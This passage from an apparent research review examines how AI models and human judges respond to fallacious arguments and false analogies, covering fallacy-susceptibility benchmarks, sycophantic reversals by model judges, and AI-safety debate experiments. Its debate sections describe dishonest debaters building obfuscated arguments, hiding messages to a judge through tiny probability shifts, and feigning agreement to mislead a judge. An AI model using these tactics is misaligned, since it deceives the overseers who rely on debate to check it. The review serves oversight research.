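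The models differed more in how often they acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%.

In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the test consists of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five kinds of bias:

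- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Among the older models, o3 and GPT-4o had the highest scores, at 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Most of the bias appeared in answers to charged questions, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. That difference is hard to interpret because the liberal and conservative questions make different claims and ask for different things. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal question asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization" while children die, and the conservative one asks why the country doesn't use the military against an invasion.

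OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show any sign of political bias. But OpenAI notes that few real conversations are politically slanted, so the figure is much less informative about the ones that are.

Neither test measures whether a model can find the flaw in a political argument. In Anthropic's test, two equally detailed essays could each rely on a false analogy and still count as even-handed. Anthropic wants Claude to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. This is very close to step 1, but the published scores don't measure it separately. The score for opposing views doesn't measure it either, because it records whether an answer includes a qualification, not whether the qualification is relevant. "However, some economists disagree" would count, although it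 gives the person who made the household argument no reason to change their mind.

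## How far flawed arguments move a judge who hears one side

A model can identify the household argument as a false analogy and still give way to someone who keeps pressing it. In a detection test, the model assesses the argument itself, but in a conversation it is answering some other question, and the speaker uses the argument to change its answer. Researchers have measured how often this works on models and, to a lesser extent, on people. Nobody appears to have measured it for false analogies specifically, so most of the evidence here comes from other fallacies or from arguments that are merely one-sided.

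### Talking a model out of a correct answer

*How Susceptible Are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2024) presents an early test called LOGICOM. One model tried over several rounds to persuade another on a controversial topic, sometimes with sound reasoning and sometimes with fallacies. Fallacies convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often than sound reasoning did, and GPT-4 69% more often. These are relative increases, so a rise from 10% of debates to about 17% would count as 69%. The topics, such as whether the school day should be longer, had no agreed answer, so a model that changed its mind hadn't clearly made a mistake.

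*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with LoFa, a benchmark of 1,952 questions whose answers anyone can look up. Each question comes with a false claim, such as that silicon, rather than oxygen, is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. For nearly every question, language models wrote arguments for the false claim using each of ten fallacies. The models had true facts from Wikipedia to work with, plus false but scientific-sounding statements that DeepSeek-R1 had invented. Another model rejected any argument that didn't contain the intended fallacy.

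The test has three steps:

1. Ask the question, and continue only if the model answers correctly.
2. State the false claim without any argument, and stop if the model accepts it.
3. Present a fallacious argument and ask the question again. Do this up to three times, and stop if the model switches to the wrong answer.

A model's resistance to a fallacy is the share of trials reaching step 3 in which it never gives the wrong answer. Saying it isn't sure counts as resisting. The table shows the remaining share, in which the model switched to the wrong answer, averaged over the four sets of questions.

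| Fallacy | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | DeepSeek V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equivocation (using a word in two senses) | 71% | 20% | 13% |
| Straw man | 43% | 22% | 15% |
| False dilemma | 26% | 16% | 9% |
| Appeal to authority | 20% | 33% | 20% |
| Hasty generalization | 15% | 12% | 6% |
| Circular reasoning | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| All ten fallacies | 23% | 16% | 11% |

All three models usually kept the right answer, but they were vulnerable to different flawed arguments. Equivocation made Llama switch answers more than three times as often as it did GPT-4, which was most vulnerable to appeals to authority. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, switched in roughly 40% of trials, compared with 23% for the largest.

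Reasoning step by step also helped. On one of the four sets of questions, it raised GPT-4's resistance to straw men from 61% to 75% and improved its resistance to eight of the other fallacies. Only its resistance to appeals to authority fell, from 39% to 37%.

These figures don't separate the effect of bad reasoning from the effect of false information. One appeal to authority describes an invented NASA press conference about the composition of the crust. A model persuaded by it has accepted a false premise, and changing its answer might have been reasonable if the press conference had happened. Step 2 removes models that accept the bare claim, but not models that would accept it whenever someone offers made-up evidence. A control argument with the same invented facts and no fallacy would have shown how much the fallacy contributed. The models also weren't tested on quite the same questions,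 because each one faced the arguments only on questions where it had passed the first two steps.

False analogy isn't one of the ten fallacy types, but some arguments labeled as other fallacies contain comparisons. In the equivocation about oxygen, the writer claims that "true abundance means standing alone, like gold in a vault", so oxygen bound up in rock doesn't count. The straw man on the same question compares measuring oxygen by weight to saying that empty space dominates a parking garage because cars fill only a fifth of it. Equivocation and straw man were the two fallacies that worked best on Llama, which is a reason to test analogies separately. However, both examples come from a single question, and the comparisons may not have contributed to the result.

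### Arguments that are true but one-sided

LoFa uses invented facts, so it is a poor match for the household argument, which misleads by leaving something out. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) uses material that is a closer match. It covers 30 controversial historical, political and religious questions, each with three to seven short arguments for the same side. Cisneros-Velarde checked the arguments by hand for false information and kept them free of rhetorical devices.

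Five open models answered each question 50 times with the arguments and 50 times without. The effect depended heavily on the format. When the arguments came as a plain paragraph before a direct yes-or-no question, gpt-oss-120b mostly answered in their favour on 60% of questions, up from 13% without them. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 10% to 43%. In another format, the prompt told the model that it had already agreed with each argument, then asked whether it agreed with the overall view. This raised that share for gpt-oss-120b from 3% to 57%. But when the prompt stated the view and asked the models to confirm it with a yes or no, nearly every answer was neutral, with or without the arguments.

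To test whether the models were simply trying to please a user who seemed to hold a view, Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones from other questions. Llama 3.3 70B's share of favourable answers in the plain-paragraph format fell from 43% to about 7%, slightly below where it had started. In that case, at least, the model was responding to what the arguments said.

It's hard to call this a failure, because the arguments were relevant, the questions had no settled answer, and a reasonable listener might have moved somewhat too. But the models' training data presumably included the opposing arguments, and on many questions the models didn't give those arguments enough weight to stay neutral.

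### Models as legal judges

Legal cases give a better idea of how newer models respond to a skilled advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, chose 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the appeal judges had disagreed with each other. They asked each model to decide a case from the facts and the central legal question, then gave it an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had ruled against, with no rebuttal.

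In one version of the test, the prompt contained only the case and the argument. In the other, it also contained the model's own earlier decision, and the argument came as the user's response. The first column of figures shows how consistently each model decided the same case when it was run repeatedly without any arguments.

| Judge, with thinking on | Gave its usual answer, no arguments | Changed sides, argument only | Changed sides, own decision shown |
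| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 44% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 88% | 74% | 46% |
| Magistral Small | 71% | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94% | 93% | 69% |

Gemini rarely changed sides, and did so about as often as its ordinary variation would predict, so the argument may not have affected its decisions at all. Qwen, by contrast, decided the same way 94% of the time when given no argument, but reversed itself in 93% of trials after one argument, so its consistency was almost no help in predicting how firmly it would hold a position.

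The same argument was five times as likely to change Claude Sonnet 4.5's decision when a user offered it as an objection. Suttle and Lillis found this pattern in all four Claude set-ups they tested and attribute it to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. If they are right, the model was responding more to the user's disagreement than to the reasoning, and a false analogy might have worked just as well.

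As with the controversial questions, a changed decision isn't necessarily an error. Experienced judges had disagreed about these cases, and GPT-5.1 was trying to write good arguments, not flawed ones. Suttle and Lillis stress that a judge who can never be persuaded is also a bad judge.

This is a problem for any test that measures only resistance, because a model can resist every false analogy by ignoring all arguments. A better test would use matched pairs. The tester could invent two countries, one that borrows in its own currency and one that borrows in dollars, and include these facts in a longer briefing. An advocate would then compare each country to a household and predict that overspending will leave it unable to pay its debts. The score would be

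discrimination = share of judges moved by the sound analogy − share moved by the false one

A model scores 0 if it accepts all the claims it is given or none of them. Inventing the countries would prevent the model from relying on training data about real ones.

### Emotional language and human judges

People have the same two tasks, noticing a fallacy and not being persuaded by it, and an experiment suggests that they can do one without the other. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) took 200 short fallacious arguments from LOGIC, the quiz-based collection used in several of the detection tests. Four language models rewrote them in more emotional language, producing 800 new versions. Some versions added a vivid image or a personal story. Others used more loaded words, so that people who "don't like" K-pop became people who "hate" it.

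Three people read each argument, chose one of five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing it was from 1 to 5. They judged 91% of the original arguments fallacious, compared with 86% of the emotional versions. They also identified the specific fallacy less accurately in the emotional versions, with the average F1 score falling from 0.56 to about 0.48. The emotional versions were rated only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing, and most ratings were 1, the lowest possible score.

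The split is clearest with loaded words, which lowered the F1 score to 0.47 but made the arguments slightly less convincing than the originals. Personal stories made the arguments slightly more convincing. Still, judgements of fallacy and convincingness are related, since readers rated arguments in which they saw no fallacy 0.9 standard deviations above average.

Readers also did worse at naming fallacies when they reported feeling fear (0.28) or sadness (0.34) than when they reported enjoyment (0.53) or no emotion (0.44). This is only a correlation, since readers reported their own emotions, and those who were frightened by an argument may differ from the rest. The models were bad at producing an intended emotion. In an earlier check, readers perceived a different one 74% of the time.

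The experiment provides only limited evidence about persuasion. Every argument was fallacious, so the 91% doesn't show how many sound arguments people would have flagged. Unlike someone scrolling through the news, the readers had just done a quiz on fallacies and knew they were looking for them. None of the five fallacies was false analogy.

### Whether analogies and metaphors persuade people

Researchers have studied comparisons themselves more, though mostly metaphors. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky ran the best-known experiment, which is disputed. They gave people a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city that described crime either as a beast preying on the city or as a virus infecting it. People who read the "beast" version were more likely to propose tougher policing, and less likely to propose looking for causes and reforming society, than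 people who read the "virus" version. Hardly anyone named the metaphor as an influence. Most pointed to the crime statistics, which were identical in both versions.

In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments and found no such effect. They added a version without a metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked people's opinions before they read the text. Support for tougher enforcement went up after people read about crime, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded in 2015 with new experiments in which the metaphors did have an effect. They argued that public opinion about crime had shifted since the original study, so researchers needed to recheck which policies people associated with each metaphor. An effect this sensitive to the policy options offered is probably not large.

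Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, have similar results. In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard found that metaphorical messages were more persuasive than literal ones, but the average correlation was only about 0.07. If half of an audience came to agree overall, that would mean roughly 53 or 54% of those who heard the metaphor came to agree, compared with 46 or 47% of those who heard the literal version. The advantage was much larger in some conditions, such as when a message used a single new metaphor for a familiar subject. A 2018 meta-analysis by Stephanie Van Stee also found a small average advantage.

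This fits what Barnes and Hicks found in Britain, where the household analogy didn't change what people wanted done about the budget. But calling crime a beast leaves readers to work out what follows, so it isn't an argument by analogy. These experiments also compare figurative messages with literal ones. To learn whether flawed analogies are dangerous, researchers would need to compare them with sound analogies for the same conclusion, and see whether people could tell the two apart when nobody pointed out the flaw.

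### Whether stronger models judge better

The larger Llama models resisted fallacies better than the smaller ones, and the leading closed models mostly changed their legal decisions less often than small open ones. Results from a different kind of judging give less reason to expect that the models of late 2026 are better judges in general.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Groups of four researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the comparisons in which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference on these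 pairs 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did very well on other benchmarks, were near chance. Baig and colleagues warn that with so few pairs, it is hard to say which models judge better.

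Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it, a mistake that differs from guessing and may be easier to fix.

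The human figure is also uncertain. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Before the discussions and the filtering, it had been 53%, so researchers often disagree about which proposals are good. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

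The prompt can also change how well a model judges research. In one test in *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B had to separate research proposals that experts had judged sound from those they had judged unsound. With a standard prompt, it caught only 5% of the unsound proposals and accepted every sound one. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 56% of the unsound proposals but rejected about 26% of the sound ones. The same trade-off makes over-flagging a problem in fallacy detection, and an older model may have had no setting that avoided both errors.

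This evidence bears only indirectly on analogies. Nobody in TASTE argues for either proposal, so it doesn't measure resistance to persuasion. Its answer key records researchers' preferences, whereas a false analogy has a specific, identifiable flaw. A model might be poor at predicting which research will succeed and still notice that the United States can create dollars. But in both tasks, the judge has no list of the considerations that matter and has to decide how much weight each one deserves. TASTE gives little reason to assume that models have become good at this just because they have become better at mathematics and programming.

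## False analogies in AI debate

The judges in the last section heard only one side. In a debate, judges also hear an opponent. Before they decide whether overspending will bankrupt the United States, the opponent can point out that the country creates dollars. This protects judges from a false analogy only if the opponent finds the difference that matters and the judges recognise that it matters. Debate theory deals mostly with the opponent's task, but experiments suggest that judges can fail at theirs too.

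### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. One system wins exactly when the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Debates happen mainly during training. A system that has learned to win them honestly could later answer questions without an opponent.

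The debate proposal by Irving and colleagues depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as something to test, and expect that whether it holds will depend on the setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali because it's warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the other's previous statement instead of listing every advantage of every destination. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because switching concedes that Bali was better than Alaska. If both debaters always choose their best reply, this single line of argument is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue.

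Counting primes shows why a judge might need to check very little. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to divide her total between the numbers below 50 and the rest, and gives 15 and 11. The 11 is one too high, so Bob picks that half and Alice has to divide it again. After a few more rounds she is defending the claim that 99 is prime, and the judge can check that 99 is 9 × 11. The method works because the two halves always cover the whole range, so if a total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too.

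In a debate with one statement and one reply, Alice makes statement x, Bob makes reply y, and a judge H gives a verdict on question q. Alice can be sure of winning if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

This means she has a statement that no reply can defeat. She can be sure of winning with the household analogy only if it holds up against every reply, including the one about dollars. Irving and colleagues show that, with more turns and perfect debaters, a judge that can do only quick calculations could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

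The proof assumes that the judge, H, decides the last small question correctly. Human judges are less reliable, and Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". The case for debate therefore includes an argument by analogy, from an algorithm that makes no mistakes to a person who does, and this difference affects how well the argument supports its conclusion.

### Narrowing the household argument

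Suppose the question is whether constant overspending will bankrupt the United States. One debater argues that it will, because a state is like a household, and the opponent disagrees. The dispute could narrow like this:

| Question in dispute | Can an ordinary judge settle it? |
| --- | --- |
| Will constant overspending bankrupt the United States? | No, this is the original question |
| Is the United States like a household in the ways that lead to bankruptcy? | Not without knowing which ways those are |
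| Does a household go bankrupt because it can't get the money it owes? | Yes, from everyday experience |
| Does the United States issue the currency it owes? | Yes, by looking it up |

A judge who knows nothing about public finance can answer the last question. A debate about Lebanon's dollar debts would narrow to the same question, but the answer would be the opposite, so a judge can also use the procedure to uphold a sound analogy.

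The judge still has to accept that a borrower who can create the money it owes can't be forced to miss a payment. The first debater might reply that creating money causes inflation, and that paying lenders in money worth half as much amounts to bankruptcy. The two sides would then be arguing about what "bankrupt" means, which nobody can look up.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a rule that helps when a debater shifts the meaning of a word. The organisers save a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what it meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. If the copy answers that "bankrupt" means unable to pay, the debater can't switch the meaning to inflation without contradicting itself.

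Some disagreements about analogies are about relevance, and no fact can settle them. Two debaters might agree that the person connected to Thomson's violinist did nothing to cause the situation, and still disagree about whether that matters morally. Debate could show the judge exactly where they disagree, but the judge would still have to decide who is right.

### When every stated likeness is true

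The household argument also differs from the prime count because its parts don't cover every possible error. Any wrong number in the prime count must be in one of the two halves of the range, but the comparison between a state and a household can be wrong even though all four similarities are true. If the rules made the opponent dispute one of the four, the opponent would lose every time.

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could leave a misleading impression using only correct claims, so the honest debater could not correct it by disputing any single claim. To address this, they added a question to each round about which answer is better, given all the claims made in that round. They don't discuss analogies, but the household argument fits their description well. With the extra question, the opponent could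 grant all four similarities and then bring up the currency.

Checking parts of an argument at random would not help either. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and breaks at least one, a random check finds a problem with probability at least 1/J. If it breaks one of 50 requirements, 100 random checks would find the problem about 87% of the time. But random checks of the four similarities in the household argument would never expose its flaw, because the flaw isn't in any of them.

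People can also find it hard to combine small checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Refuting an analogy also takes more words than stating one. "A state is like a household" is six words, while the fair reply in the section on replies took 74. That reply would fit in a 100-word debate turn. But if the first debater offered five analogies in one turn, the opponent couldn't answer them all, and any left unanswered might still persuade the judge. Making debaters commit to one line of argument, as in the vacation example, would prevent this.

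### Flaws that nobody can locate

Sometimes both debaters know that a conclusion is false, but neither can find the mistake in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater can deny that it has any by picking some number X and claiming that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater can't reliably tell which, because that ability would let them find the factors.

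Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, but they found that people could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs. To build one, a debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues for that claim, and repeats the process. After ten rounds, a debater defending a wrong answer would have about five false but reasonable-sounding claims to build on.

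The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can give the same reply to a long argument that is correct, so the judge can't easily tell the flawed argument from the correct one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments that are short enough to search for a single mistake, or that still hold when a few steps are wrong.

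Anyone who understands government debt can find the flaw in the household argument, so it isn't obfuscated, but some scientific analogies might be. Suppose a model has learned from data on thousands of compounds that a new drug won't relieve pain, although it closely resembles morphine. The model may be unable to identify which of many chemical differences explains this. It could then only argue to the judge that some difference probably matters, and a dishonest opponent could make the same objection to Schaumann's correct guess that meperidine would act like morphine.

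### What prover-estimator debate changes

The 2018 theory assumed that an honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest debater who uses exponentially many. This makes debate more practical, but an honest debater could still face an argument whose flaw it can't find.

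*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses that problem by giving the debaters different jobs. The prover breaks a question into smaller claims. The estimator gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to identify the false one. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. Each estimate is reasonable, but together they imply that about one step is wrong, so the estimator can reject the conclusion without finding the mistake. Under the older rules, the estimator would have had to pick a step to attack and would have been wrong 99 times out of 100.

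According to Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, the guarantee that honest debaters can win with computing resources similar to their opponents' depends on "stability assumptions". Roughly, small errors in the estimates must not overturn a correct argument. Many long, honest arguments fail this condition because they need every step to be right.

An estimator could express doubt about an analogy without being able to explain why. In the drug example, it might give only a 30% probability that the new drug and morphine are alike in every way that matters. The judge would then have a reason not to rely on the analogy. But the estimator needs some basis for that figure, and the judge must still answer the question the debate ends on. If the judge thinks that a government's long lifespan prevents bankruptcy, better rules for the debaters won't correct the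 mistake.

### Honest debates that still mislead

Holland and colleagues argued in September 2026 that even a debate with honest statements and a correct verdict can influence a judge in unwanted ways. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. Many pieces of evidence would prove it, and the debater chooses those that also suggest that the owner neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict on safety but also forms a view about who is to blame, which nobody debated.

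The proof uses the 2023 rules, with a debater who reports the probability of each step in a long calculation. The debater can push every report slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message. If each push has size Δ, the information that reaches the judge over T rounds grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a limit. Pushes one-tenth as large therefore need about 100 times as many rounds to convey the same information, but each can be too small for the opponent to challenge successfully.

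Holland and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, which lets the opponent challenge the average error over many rounds. With suitable settings, an honest debater still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who keeps pushing in the same direction wins less than 1%, but the judge has to do more checking. These are theorems about a simplified model, and the study doesn't test them on AI systems.

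As a debater would normally use it, the household argument leads the judge to the wrong verdict through true statements. The theorem concerns a different failure, which occurs in debates that end correctly. An analogy could cause that failure too. Suppose the debate were instead about whether the United States spent more than it raised last year, and the debater for the correct answer compared the country to a family living beyond its means. The judge would reach the right verdict but might also conclude that the country will go bankrupt.

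Even this example goes slightly beyond the proof, which measures how much the judge could learn about something nobody asked about, and what the judge learns might be true. Holland and colleagues mention in a footnote that a debater could instead aim to distort the judge's beliefs, and that version would cover the false belief about bankruptcy.

### Experiments where the judge lacked the evidence

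Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant usually has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this comparison, using debaters who could read a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges did better with debate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc attribute many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

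Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, again with a hidden story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that human judges in Khan's study reached up to 88% accuracy. Debaters selected for persuasiveness helped judges more. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

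Both situations can arise with the household argument. A judge who doesn't know that the United States owes its debt in dollars is like someone who can't read the story, and the opponent can supply the missing fact. A judge who knows this but hasn't connected it with bankruptcy needs help with the reasoning. The experiments give more reason to expect that debate will help with the first problem than with the second.

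### Experiments with people's existing beliefs

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics as judges. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to reference sources. The judges assessed each claim before and after three rounds of discussion, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

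*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a newer experiment, published in October 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. It covers ten technical topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, and 100 narrower questions about them. The experiment divided 507 people among five conditions. Going by the percentages, about 92 of them probably judged the basic debates.

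| Human judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 claims, everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Technical topics | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved people's accuracy in both experiments, but consultancy improved it only among sceptics, who improved with both methods. Debate's gain of 16 points on technical topics probably overstates its effect, because the debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, and people who start below 50% on a two-option question tend to move towards 50% when they answer again. Still, the debate group ended above 50%.

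The COVID-19 results also show that an opponent can keep people from being talked out of a right answer. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one, the person kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Among people with mainstream views, 23% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates.

Model judges had mixed results in the October study:

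| Model judge, no added beliefs | Before debate | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma are statistically significant. The models already answered most questions correctly before the debate, so they had less room to improve than people did, which partly explains the contrast between humans and models in the paper's title. Gemma's decline is harder to explain this way. Its accuracy fell from nearly three-quarters to chance level after it read a debate in which one side had argued for the truth.

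The researchers also gave some judges a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under this condition from 4% to 20%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8%. A judge who already thinks states are like households might therefore become more confident in the analogy after hearing both sides.

Using several judges helped people more than models. When groups of people voted after a debate, with confident members' votes counting more, their accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Panels of three identical Claude judges did worse when they had to reach a consensus, and correct minorities gave in more often than mistaken ones. Identical judges would probably also miss the same flaws in an analogy.

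### What the debaters said

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash identify the persuasion strategies in their transcripts, and counted a strategy only when both models detected it.

| Strategy | Debaters | Consultants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicting evidence | 67% | 43–56% |
| Critical thinking | 25–28% | 15–23% |
| Alternative explanations | 23–27% | 25–35% |
| Inconsistencies or fallacies | 7–8% | 0–3% |

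The ranges cover judges with different views and, for consultants, both right and wrong answers. Stories and appeals to empathy were rare. "Inconsistencies or fallacies" probably means pointing these out in the other side's case. If so, debaters seldom attacked the reasoning and usually offered contrary evidence. Contrary evidence makes sense for medical claims, but it doesn't expose a false analogy whose premises are all true. The table has no row for analogies, so it doesn't show how often debaters used them or whether they worked.

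Debaters may also argue differently when defending something they would normally reject. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded which side four models consistently took on 145 moral and other subjective questions. The models then debated both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four won more often when defending their original side, which mildly supports the idea that lying is harder.

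But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, without being told which side the model had taken, it rated those for the opposite side as clearer and more relevant. So an argument can look better on its own and still lose the debate. Carro and colleagues also found that Haiku chose the same side of a question in about 85% of debates, whoever was arguing for it. Its own leanings may have mattered more than the arguments. When the debaters spoke in turn rather than simultaneously, Haiku also favoured whoever spoke second, so a false analogy in the last turn would benefit from that preference and go unanswered.

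### Whether judges use the opponent's objection

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied how judges responded to an objection. They tested debate as a reward signal, a way to decide which answers a model should learn from. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. A critic then checked the answer and could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. The consultancy version had no critic.

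The table shows how much the critic improved the judges' F1 scores. It also shows how often, in a sample of correct verdicts, the judges worked something out for themselves instead of just summarising what the other models had written.

| Debaters and judge | Gain in F1, in points | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
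| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the two pairs without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising right answers, and the judges did less checking after a critic had responded. Five pairs are too few to tell which of these problems mattered more. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any pair.

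In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. This is encouraging, because over-flagging would have led them to reject more right answers. But a judge can test an objection to a computer program by working through an example, and it has no equally mechanical way to test whether the power to create dollars matters. Elasky and colleagues leave questions that are harder to check, like this one, to future work.

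*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tests cooperation between models as an alternative to debate. It uses 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Each model looks for the crux, the specific point that explains the disagreement, and may adopt the other's answer. The judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, averaged 62.1% accuracy with this method, 49.2% with debate, 57.0% when they read independent arguments from both models, and 19.6% alone.

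Debate therefore did about as well as choosing at random between the two answers. But cooperation worked mostly because the judge had little to decide. The models nearly always reached agreement, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on, right or wrong. Always choosing the better model's answer would have scored 64.6%. Cooperation's advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges.

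Looking for the crux suits the household argument, since the crux is whether the state can create the money it owes. But Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth. A model whose goal was to get the judge to accept the analogy could pretend to be persuaded by it, and the judge would probably accept the two models' agreement.

### The opponent's advantage and the judge's burden

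None of these experiments isolates arguments by analogy, so they support only an inference about the household argument. Optimists can point out that an opponent needs to find just one relevant difference to defeat the analogy. Stronger models are also better than older ones at matching cases and finding known flaws. An able opponent should therefore usually find the flaw, and the experiments with people suggest that hearing about it would help.

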